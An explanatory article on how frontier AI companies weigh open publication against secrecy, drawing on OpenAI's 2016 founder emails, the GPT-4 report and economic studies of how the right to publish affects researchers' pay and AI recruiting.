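# Open publication and secrecy at frontier AI companies: recruiting researchers and controlling who deploys powerful models

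## What AI companies can publish or withhold, and how the dispute began

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models that are among the most capable so far. Each company must decide how much of its research to make public and whether outsiders may run its models on their own computers. Open publication means releasing research methods and results in papers, reports or code that anyone can read. Secrecy means keeping methods, results or models inside the company, by policy or by contract. Supporters of openness argue that it attracts researchers, speeds up science and spreads power over the technology, while supporters of secrecy argue that it protects a company's lead over its rivals and keeps powerful models away from careless or hostile users.

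### The emails of 2 January 2016

A short email exchange from OpenAI's first weeks shows both sides of the argument. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led Google's rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair and one of its funders. In interviews, Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI, meaning AI that its makers give away for anyone to use and modify. Hassabis wrote that openness was no panacea for safety and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

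Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered. He restated Alexander's worry that if AI improved very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

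OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post responding to a lawsuit from Musk, and ended the quotation just before the words on recruitment. Those words appear in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, where the name of the man who wrote to Musk is redacted. A 2026 court document, available in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identifies him as Hassabis.

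These few lines concern hiring, control of the technology, and the choice between few AI systems and many. Sutskever's parenthetical remark is about hiring. Musk had made a similar point on 8 December 2015, while the founders were drafting OpenAI's launch announcement, when he told his co-chair Sam Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". Sutskever's worry about the unscrupulous builder is about control, since nobody can take back a method once it is public. OpenAI's public position was that many systems would be safer than few. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer for *Wired* arguing that many agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Alexander had written his essay against that view.

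Other emails in the archive show the founders considering limits on openness, which complicates reading the bracket as an admission that openness was only a recruiting tactic. In June 2015 Altman was already expecting an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman's draft for *Wired* also conceded that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term. The founders were therefore willing to admit in public that the openness was provisional, though Brockman's draft didn't mention recruitment. The emails are good evidence of what Sutskever believed about hiring, but they don't show whether he was right.

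### What there is to disclose

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text, which takes a great many specialised chips. Developers usually then tune the model further, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training moves it towards the kind they prefer.

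Training a model produces a set of files full of numbers. Anyone who has those files and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the files, often under a licence and often without the training data or code. With hosted access, the developer keeps the files and lets people send requests to its own or a partner's machines through an app or a programming interface.

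"Open" and "closed" are therefore rather coarse words. A company can disclose or withhold each of these things separately:

- The existence of a result. In February 2024 OpenAI gave the public a "sneak peek" at Sora, its text-to-video system, as Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024). A preview of that kind tells outsiders that something can be done and very little about how.
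- The idea. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". OpenAI then built its GPT models on it.
- The full training method, meaning the settings, the hardware, the amount of computing and the order of the steps. Readers of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) get almost none of this. They learn that GPT-4 is a transformer, that it learned to predict the next token, and that human feedback came afterwards.
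- Code. With GPT-4, OpenAI released Evals, its software for testing models, while keeping the model itself.
- Training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI named two broad kinds, publicly available data and data under licence from other parties, and stopped there.
- Weights. Meta put those of a large model online in October 2026, with Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta advertises that it runs on a high-end Apple desktop computer.
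- Hosted access. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by early 2024, and none of them held its weights.
- Safety findings. Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.
- What staff may say. Albergotti found leading companies asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret. Contracts did some of this work much earlier: the template that Brockman was sending to OpenAI's first recruits in November 2015 promised them a confidentiality agreement along with the offer letter.

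Publishing a paper and releasing a model's weights have different effects, though arguments about openness often conflate them. A paper names its authors and lets other researchers build on the work, but anyone who wants the model still needs the data, chips and staff to train one. Releasing the weights lets others run the model without training it. However, the weights may reveal little about how the developer produced them, and they do less than a paper to show which researcher had the idea.

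### From the founding promise to GPT-4 and after

When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The announcement covered research and did not commit the company to releasing every finished system, although many people later remembered it that way.

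The clearest break came in March 2023 with GPT-4. In the technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how it built the data set, or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The company still published scores on dozens of exams, a long account of the risks it foresaw, and the Evals code.

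One passage shows how finely a company can cut the information it gives out. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computing, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models' results. The constant c stands for error that no amount of computing would remove. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, and it proved highly accurate. That is a real scientific result, and a useful one for anybody planning a large training run. But OpenAI drew the accompanying chart with GPT-4's own computing set to 1, so readers can see that the method works without learning how much computing the company had used.

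In an interview that Vincent published as *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), Sutskever said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become unbelievably potent. As a reason for withholding research, safety was "not yet as salient" as competition, he said, though he expected that to change. He gave Fortune (2023) the two reasons in the same order. He also regarded training data as technology, and OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters.

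Sutskever's remark "We were wrong" is slightly odd given the 2016 email, because he had expected all along that OpenAI would become less open for safety reasons. By 2023 it had done so, but by his own account mainly because GPT-4 had been hard to build and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety and commercial arguments had come to support the same policy, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much each influenced the decision.

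The critics whom Vincent interviewed or quoted had different complaints. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a software company, said that people who cannot see what a model learned from cannot judge where it will fail, and compared such a model to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, granted that OpenAI had every right to keep its methods secret, but thought this set a bad precedent, because outside researchers could not suggest fixes to a system they knew nothing about. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good, but she worried about the centralisation of power and did not think individual companies should be making such decisions. Sutskever conceded that everyone would learn more about the models if more people studied them, and said OpenAI had given some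 academic institutions access for that purpose.

Company policies have since moved both towards and away from openness. On 31 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled its American rivals, Altman said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about openness and that he favoured publishing more of its research (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). Reports of tighter rules for papers at Google DeepMind followed two months later (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Later that year, Meta's research group FAIR reportedly made its internal review stricter (The Decoder, *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*). Meta kept its first Muse Spark model closed in 2026, but released the weights of a smaller model in August (SiliconANGLE,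 *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and those of the very large Muse Spark Open in October.

### How much companies publish now

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure the change by counting conference papers, which are the main form of publication in AI.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022 and checked their funding acknowledgements for companies. The share that acknowledged industry money rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

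Acknowledgements are an odd way to measure this, though. They pick up a university group that thanks Google for a grant, but may well miss a paper by Google's own staff, who have less reason to thank their employer. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, so they used another instead.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five conferences, including NeurIPS, for the years 2014 to 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify which papers had an author from industry, and it was right about 96 percent of the time on 160 papers they had labelled by hand. The share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since.

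Companies' share of papers can fall without companies publishing fewer of them. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the industry share would have had to drop by more than about 45 percent for the number of company papers to fall. Part of the decline in share may reflect growth in papers from outside industry.

The papers that do appear have become more open. The proportion of experimental papers that shared both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic ones, although in 2024 academic papers shared code more often at all five conferences. Coakley and colleagues suspect that a selection effect explains the industry papers' fuller documentation. The work companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic,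 with code and data that no longer give anyone a competitive advantage.

If that is right, the counts are least informative about the research that matters most here. Neither group could count work that a company never wrote up, or reports that appeared only on a company's website or a public server for unreviewed papers. Gnewuch and Ruas think industry has been moving towards those outlets, and give the reports on GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA as examples. Counting papers also gives a paper on a minor benchmark the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies were still publishing plenty of papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. Both data sets end before the stricter reviews of 2025, so they don't capture any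 effect those reviews had on the number of papers.

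## Why researchers value the right to publish

When Sutskever wrote in 2016 that OpenAI should share its work "for recruitment purposes", he assumed that good researchers want to publish enough for it to affect which job they take. Economists have tested that assumption, mostly on biologists and mostly before the AI boom. They usually look at pay, because if researchers like to publish, an employer that forbids it should have to pay more to hire the same person. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential, the same term they use for the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs.

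### What a researcher gets from a paper

Academic science credits a discovery to whoever publishes it first. A researcher whose employer keeps a result secret gets no credit, and someone else may get it by publishing the same result a year later. An employer can therefore grant or refuse its researchers recognition from their peers. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 studies of company publishing, describes this recognition as a form of payment in kind. It can also be self-reinforcing, because well-known scientists attract others who want to work with them.

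A paper is also proof of ability that later employers can see. In a secretive company, only colleagues and managers know how good a researcher is, which makes it harder for the researcher to find another job. The economist Scott Stern, whose study of biologists is the best-known work on the subject, explained in MIT News' *Putting lab life under the lens* that an employer who stops scientists from showing others how good they are will pay "a tremendous wage premium". Papers also give employers an easy way to judge their own staff, and Rotolo and colleagues cite a finding that laboratory employees in biopharmaceutical companies who published more received larger bonuses. But rivals can read the same papers and see whom to poach. Roach and Sauermann (2011) point out in *The Price of Silence* that a scientist who accepts low pay now to build up a record may ask for much more later, or leave.

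Some researchers want to publish to add to public knowledge, and they seem to require the most money to give it up. In a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Roach and Sauermann found that people who valued publishing as a way to advance science required a larger pay premium to forgo it than people who valued papers mainly for their use in the job market. Presumably, higher pay makes up for lost papers more easily when the papers were a way to earn more. A patent might also satisfy a scientist who wants recognition, but hardly one who wants the result to be open to all. By the same reasoning, a company that restricts papers but releases a model's weights may satisfy some of the public-spirited researchers, but not those who want credit.

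Publishing also gives researchers access to other people's science. According to work reviewed by Rotolo and colleagues, scientists are more willing to share data, early findings and details of their methods with people they expect to share in return, and they may shut out those who only take. One economist called a company's basic research its "admission ticket" to academic networks. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) tested this idea by examining whether companies made more use of a scientist's knowledge after both had taken part in the same computer science conference, which is about as close to AI as this literature gets. People choose conferences for reasons connected with their work, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore used direct flights, which make a scientist more likely to attend but should not otherwise affect whether a particular company uses the work.

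Companies learned from the scientists they met at conferences, but only if they took part intensively; sending a few people to listen apparently achieves little. The effect was stronger for companies that both sponsored a conference and presented papers there, and was concentrated among the most prominent companies and scientists. Frontier AI companies are among the most prominent in their field, so they may have more to lose than most by staying silent.

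Companies also have reasons to publish that are unrelated to keeping their staff happy. Rotolo and colleagues list three besides hiring and access to outside knowledge: managing patents, building a reputation with investors and partners, and helping to sell products. Publishing helps with patents because once a finding is public, nobody else can patent it as new. In 1994 the drug company Merck put data on human gene sequences into the public domain, which kept others from claiming genes that Merck might need for its own drugs. Given these motives, a company's papers are weak evidence that its researchers insisted on publishing. Some of the life scientists that Sauermann and Roach surveyed seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a company may occasionally want papers more than its scientists do.

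### Stern's study of job offers

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, distinguished two ways openness could affect pay. The preference effect lowers pay because researchers who like publishing will accept less money for a job that allows it. The productivity effect raises pay because a company that takes part in open science may hear of useful discoveries sooner and earn more from its research, and its researchers can bargain for a share of the gain.

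Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, goes through Stern's model. With simpler letters, the pay of a researcher of ability g is

w = g × b at a company that does not practise open science, and

w = g × (b + f × p − t) at a company that does.

Here b is what a unit of ability is worth to the first company, p is the extra value it has with open science, f is the fraction of this extra value the researcher captures, and t is the value the researcher places on open science. The open company pays less if t is greater than f × p.

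Salaries show only the net effect of researchers' taste for open science, which lowers pay, and any productivity gain from it, which raises pay. In an invented example, a researcher with an ability of 1 would earn $100,000 without open science (b) and would give up $30,000 to do it (t). Open science also makes the researcher $25,000 more productive (p), and the researcher captures 40 percent of that gain (f), or $10,000. The resulting salary is $80,000, a discount of 20 percent, although the researcher's taste for open science is worth 30 percent. If there is a productivity effect, then, the measured discount understates how much researchers value open science.

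A bigger difficulty is that the ablest scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. If an economist compares a star at an open company with a mediocre scientist at a secretive one, the star earns more, and openness appears to raise pay. Stern couldn't observe ability directly, but he noticed that young scientists often hold several job offers at once. Comparing the offers made to one person holds ability constant.

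Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, at a leading university or medical centre. Sixty-six of them had received more than one job offer, and together they had 164. For each offer, he recorded the basic salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the scientist could continue existing projects.

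When Stern compared offers across different people, the more open employers appeared to pay slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. They paid significantly less when he compared offers made to the same person. His main estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale of salary, which Williams describes as a discount of about 20 percent, though the exact conversion is 17 percent. Stern's 1999 working paper put the discount at 25 percent, and MIT News later gave a range of 20 to 25 percent. The lower figure, from the published version, is the better one to use.

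Stern wrote that the findings "depend critically" on comparing offers to the same person. This would be expected if abler people get better offers in every respect, because a comparison that ignores ability should then hide the discount. But the result rests on 66 people and on the assumption that their offers were otherwise alike. Williams lists three conditions that must hold: the offers must be equally serious, the employers must not differ systematically in what they know about the candidate, and openness must not come with some other feature of the job that Stern didn't record. Stern checked some of this and found that accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, and that the result was similar when he left out academic jobs.

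Publishing's share of the discount is less clear. Stern's measures of openness included freedom to continue one's own research, and he also found lower pay in jobs that let people choose their projects and work with good colleagues. The economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein treated his discount as the price of control over one's research, and built a theory on it in 2008. In their model, as Williams describes it, a company has to pay scientists more because it can order them to work on things they find dull. For example, a drug might be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the first stage success is unlikely, so it makes sense to hire scientists cheaply and let them work on what they like. By the last stage their wages matter little compared with the payoff, and the owner wants control.

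The same trade-off should apply to publication, though their model does not cover it. A young laboratory far from any product would let researchers publish and save on salaries, then restrict publication as a product came closer, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

### Researchers who would give it up for nothing

Stern's discount is an average, which can hide large differences between researchers. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. They asked how each candidate would choose between a job that allowed publishing and a better-paid one that did not. Some candidates would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

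A secretive company can look for scientists who don't mind giving up publication. If a third of qualified applicants are indifferent to publishing, a company with 500 posts needs a pool of 1,500 to fill them without paying a premium. Scientists also sort themselves before an employer meets them. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and resources.

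Companies that hire scientists who are indifferent to publishing may miss the best ones. Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, valued publishing more. Sauermann and Roach concluded from their survey of life scientists that a company that recruits people with little interest in publishing risks a less able workforce, and that companies are unlikely to attract top scientists if they don't let them publish.

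Top graduates also cost more to hire even where publishing is allowed. This is consistent with Stern, who compared what different employers would pay the same person. Suppose a star graduate will work for $200,000 at an open company or $240,000 at a secretive one, while an ordinary graduate asks for $150,000 or $155,000. The open company gets the star for $40,000 less than the secretive one would have to pay, but still pays $50,000 more than it would for the ordinary graduate. The survey does rule out the hope that openness will bring in brilliant people at ordinary salaries. An earlier working paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), went further and suggested that some companies may have to pay their scientists extra to publish.

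The two studies also differed in their subjects and methods. Stern's biologists had stayed in academic research after their doctorates, so they were probably keener on publishing than most people who go into industry. He recorded real offers, whereas the later surveys asked about hypothetical jobs. Survey respondents can say that they would never work in secret, or that they wouldn't mind, without having to act on it. Still, the results are fairly consistent. Many researchers care about publishing, plenty don't, and those companies most want to hire tend to care more.

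### What a company might save

Suppose a company employs 500 researchers and would have to pay each of them $600,000 a year if it kept their work secret. If each values the right to publish at 10 percent of that pay, the company can pay each $60,000 less by letting them publish, which saves it $30 million a year. It must weigh that saving against the value of any lead it loses when rivals read the papers. If the lead is worth $1 billion a year, then on these figures alone publishing stops being worthwhile once it destroys more than 3 percent of that value.

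The saving changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Pay in a secretive job | Value of publishing to a researcher | Yearly saving on 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600,000 | 10 percent of pay | $30 million |
| Discount as large as Stern's | $600,000 | 17 percent of pay | $51 million |
| A third of researchers indifferent | $600,000 | 10 percent for the rest | $20 million |
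| Very high pay, value is a share | $6 million | 10 percent of pay | $300 million |
| Very high pay, value is a fixed sum | $6 million | $60,000 | $30 million |

In the third case the company has to pay the indifferent researchers the full $600,000, because they would otherwise take the better-paid job at a secretive rival.

The last two rows differ by a factor of ten, and it isn't clear which is more accurate. If publishing is worth a fixed $60,000, that equals a tenth of a $600,000 salary but only a hundredth of a $6 million one. At the higher salary, the company still saves $30 million, but on a payroll of $3 billion. A company that spends that much on researchers presumably expects their work to be worth even more, so losing a little of its lead would outweigh the saving.

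Stern estimated the discount as a percentage of pay, but his data came from young biologists' salaries, so the estimate doesn't show what happens at ten times the pay. His model suggests that the answer depends on why pay is high. Within one job market, abler people earn more and also value open science more, so the discount is a constant share of pay. But if salaries rise for everybody because AI has become more profitable (in the model, b rises and t stays the same), the discount stays the same in dollars and shrinks as a share of pay.

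How much researchers value publishing also depends on why they want to publish. If they want to impress their next employer, a paper's value should rise with what that employer pays. Recognition and public-spiritedness have no such link to salaries, but someone who already earns millions may hardly notice another $60,000, and might turn down far more than that to publish a discovery. Very high pay probably also changes who applies. Sauermann and Roach found that the more people care about money, the less pay they will give up to publish, so a company that recruits with enormous salaries may end up with researchers who don't much mind not publishing.

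Very high pay probably weakens the argument that publishing saves on wages. It does less to weaken the argument that publishing attracts particular people who would otherwise not join. If secrecy puts off five exceptional researchers, each worth $10 million a year more to the company than the person it hires instead, the company loses $50 million a year, which is more than the whole wage saving in the starting example.

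### From biologists to AI researchers

Most of this evidence comes from a few industries. Of the 72 company-level studies in the review by Rotolo and colleagues, 49 covered a single sector, typically one such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals. A drug company can patent a molecule and then publish a paper about it with little risk. A method for training a language model is harder to protect with a patent, because the company that holds it can rarely tell whether a rival is using the method. Publishing is just as attractive to the researcher, but the employer stands to lose more from it, so even a large wage discount might not persuade an AI company to allow it.

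The biologists and doctoral candidates were also at the start of their careers, when few people know how good they are. One more paper should help them more than it would help a senior AI researcher who already has several famous papers and may be able to point to a well-known model instead. Stern also measured only basic salary. Where shares and bonuses make up much of a researcher's pay, the discount on salary could differ greatly from the discount on the whole package. For all these reasons, the percentages are poor guides to AI. The wide variation between individuals is more likely to apply, since it appeared both among life scientists and in the broader survey of science and engineering.

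Employers can also make up for secrecy with other attractions. Roach and Sauermann later found, according to the business school ESMT Berlin, that able graduates at startups earned roughly 20 percent less than their peers at established companies. People who joined startups highly valued autonomy and the chance to work with cutting-edge technology. A frontier AI company can offer such technology, including models and computing power that few universities could afford, and some researchers may give up publishing in exchange for access to it.

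## How openness and secrecy have affected hiring at AI companies

The wage studies of biologists and doctoral students don't show whether AI companies publish in order to recruit, or whether they lose researchers when they stop publishing. Economists have studied AI recruiting using job advertisements and conference records, mostly from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The evidence on what happens when a company becomes more secretive comes from the recent history of a few companies, each of which was changing several other things at the same time.

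### Do companies publish in order to hire?

Nur Ahmed, a management researcher at MIT, combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million papers from the American AI industry. He found that companies that tried harder to recruit AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring (*Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*). *The Big Reveal* (2022), an earlier account of the work, reports that the link was strongest for companies seeking highly skilled scientists, such as those with doctorates.

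A correlation of this kind could easily run the other way. A company that makes a discovery may publish it and then hire people to develop it, or a new research director may want both more staff and more papers. To get around this, Ahmed used the fact that AI matters more to some companies' business than to others'. Suppose AI suddenly becomes much better at ranking search results but no better at making cement. A search company now needs AI staff, and a cement company doesn't, for reasons that have nothing to do with how either feels about publishing. If the search company then posts 100 more AI jobs than the cement company and publishes five more papers, the estimate is one extra paper for every 20 job posts. (These numbers are invented.)

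The method relies on the strong assumption that exposure to AI affects publishing only through hiring. A search company that starts using AI everywhere will also do more AI research, and some of that research would probably be published even if nobody at the company cared about recruiting. The stronger link for jobs that require doctorates fits Ahmed's explanation, since people with doctorates are scarce and can ask for more. It also fits the explanation that companies hiring people with doctorates do more research.

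*Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of corporate science, offers another reason to publish. A company's papers influence outside researchers, whose later work the company can use. Companies that own the other things needed to exploit the results stand to gain most. A large AI company with its own chips and products seems to fit that description well. It might publish and hire in a growing field because it wants universities to work on the same problems.

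Ahmed used machine learning to classify companies' papers and found that companies balanced recruiting against the risk of leaks by letting researchers publish work of less commercial value. The shortage of scientists did not lead companies to disclose more projects in both a patent and a paper, so they apparently weren't using patents to protect the work in the extra papers. Coakley and colleagues suspected a similar choice of papers in the industry research that still reaches conferences.

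The study is good evidence that companies publish in order to recruit, as Sutskever proposed in 2016. It does not show whether the papers brought in staff, because Ahmed measured what companies published when they wanted staff, not who accepted their offers.

### What a paper does for its author

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) draws on a much larger set of career histories to show how companies use papers when they choose whom to hire. It matches about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers with their online professional profiles, and looks at who went to work at six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. About 5 percent of those who finished doctorates in 2005 were at one of these companies three years later, compared with about 11 percent of those who finished in 2020.

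People with more AI papers were more likely to join the six companies, but that may be because they were more able. To separate the effect of publishing from that of ability, the economists used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which since 2017 has made public all its submissions, accepted or not, and the referees' scores. Decisions on middling papers involve a lot of luck. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, 60 percent of the papers accepted in a first review were rejected in a second.

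Miserocchi and colleagues took some 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the referees' ratings and from facts such as age, education and earlier jobs. Each rejected author then received a weight of

p / (1 − p)

so that a rejected author who had had an 80 percent chance counted four times, and one who had had a 20 percent chance counted a quarter. After weighting, the rejected authors looked like the accepted ones on average in nearly everything the economists could observe, and they compared how many in each group later joined a top firm.

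Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points in the following year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Without weighting, the overall effect was 2.4 points, still about half as much again as the rate for rejected authors. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points by the third year. Even after weighting, accepted papers had average ratings 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so a little of the effect may come from better work.

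This finding reflects what employers want more than what researchers want. Papers written at a university stay public wherever their authors later work, and secretive companies can read them as easily as open ones can. A secretive company can therefore choose researchers by the work they published elsewhere, at least early in their careers. Discovery Loop, a startup that four well-known Google researchers founded in August 2026, advertises on its website that its founders include three of the most-cited researchers in AI, and they earned those citations at an employer that let them publish.

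Companies can also recruit at a conference without presenting anything. Sponsoring ICLR costs $5,000 to $100,000 and includes a booth, and sponsors often hold recruiting events. Among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining a sponsor within three years by 10 percentage points. Most of that effect came from the six big companies, which sponsor nearly every year and might have hired these people anyway. For smaller sponsors, the effect was only about 1 point within a year of the conference. There was no such effect for companies that had sponsored the year before or the year after instead, so attending seems to help a little. Baruffaldi and Poege found that companies had to take part intensively to learn anything from a conference, but recruiting a few students may require less involvement.

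The recruits published less after they moved, which counts against the idea that researchers insist on publishing. Five years after the move, people who had joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57 percent fewer papers a year, and 46 percent fewer AI papers, relative to people who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found much the same with different data in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, which linked 42,000 AI researchers to American census records of jobs and pay. Researchers who left universities permanently for industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained far more patents, and their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

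These researchers accepted jobs in which they would publish much less. Some presumably moved into engineering or found products more interesting, so the drop in publishing doesn't show that their employers forbade papers. Nor does it show that the researchers didn't care about publishing, because the pay gap at the very top had become so wide that even someone who valued papers highly might leave for industry. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

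Miserocchi and colleagues also found no link between publishing in a given year and still being at a top firm the next year. Publishing might make people happier to stay, but it also attracts recruiters, so the two effects could cancel out.

This evidence comes from a more open period than the present. The samples of graduates and first-time ICLR authors end in 2020, although the economists followed their careers to 2023, and the economists' six top firms include IBM but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The big companies were still publishing important work, and researchers who joined them became relatively more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations. Someone joining a generative AI team today might reasonably expect fewer chances to publish than someone who joined Google in 2018, who could expect to publish less than a professor but still write a famous paper.

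### Apple and DeepSeek

Apple is the best-known case of a secretive company that opened up. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at NeurIPS that Apple would start publishing its machine learning research. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) called recruiting the most likely reason, but this was the reporter's guess. At the time, Apple had not explained how much it would release.

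Apple sponsored ICLR, a machine learning research conference, at least five times between 2017 and 2025. But nobody can say what the publishing policy achieved without knowing how many good candidates turned Apple down before and after the announcement. Demand for AI researchers was rising everywhere in those years, so Apple would have hired more of them anyway. Publishing didn't make its staff hard to poach. By August 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees were working at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and Apple was suing OpenAI over how it had recruited. Many of the 400 may have been engineers or designers with no interest in papers, and OpenAI was itself keeping the methods behind its best models secret.

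Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has argued that openness helps with recruiting. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek lost nothing important by publishing papers and releasing models. He said that technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that a company that gives things away earns respect and becomes culturally attractive.

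Liang was speaking six months before DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made the company famous, so he wasn't explaining a success after the fact. But he was an employer describing his own workplace, and openness was only one of the attractions he listed. He also mentioned very hard problems and a computing cluster that staff could use without asking for approval. A young researcher in China choosing between DeepSeek and a large internet company would have weighed all of these together. DeepSeek was also behind the American leaders at the time, so it had less to lose by publishing than they did.

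### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made its publication review stricter. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing.

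The best figures on DeepMind's staffing come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Over roughly the same period, its share of hires for these kinds of jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent to 18.6 percent. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the new publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

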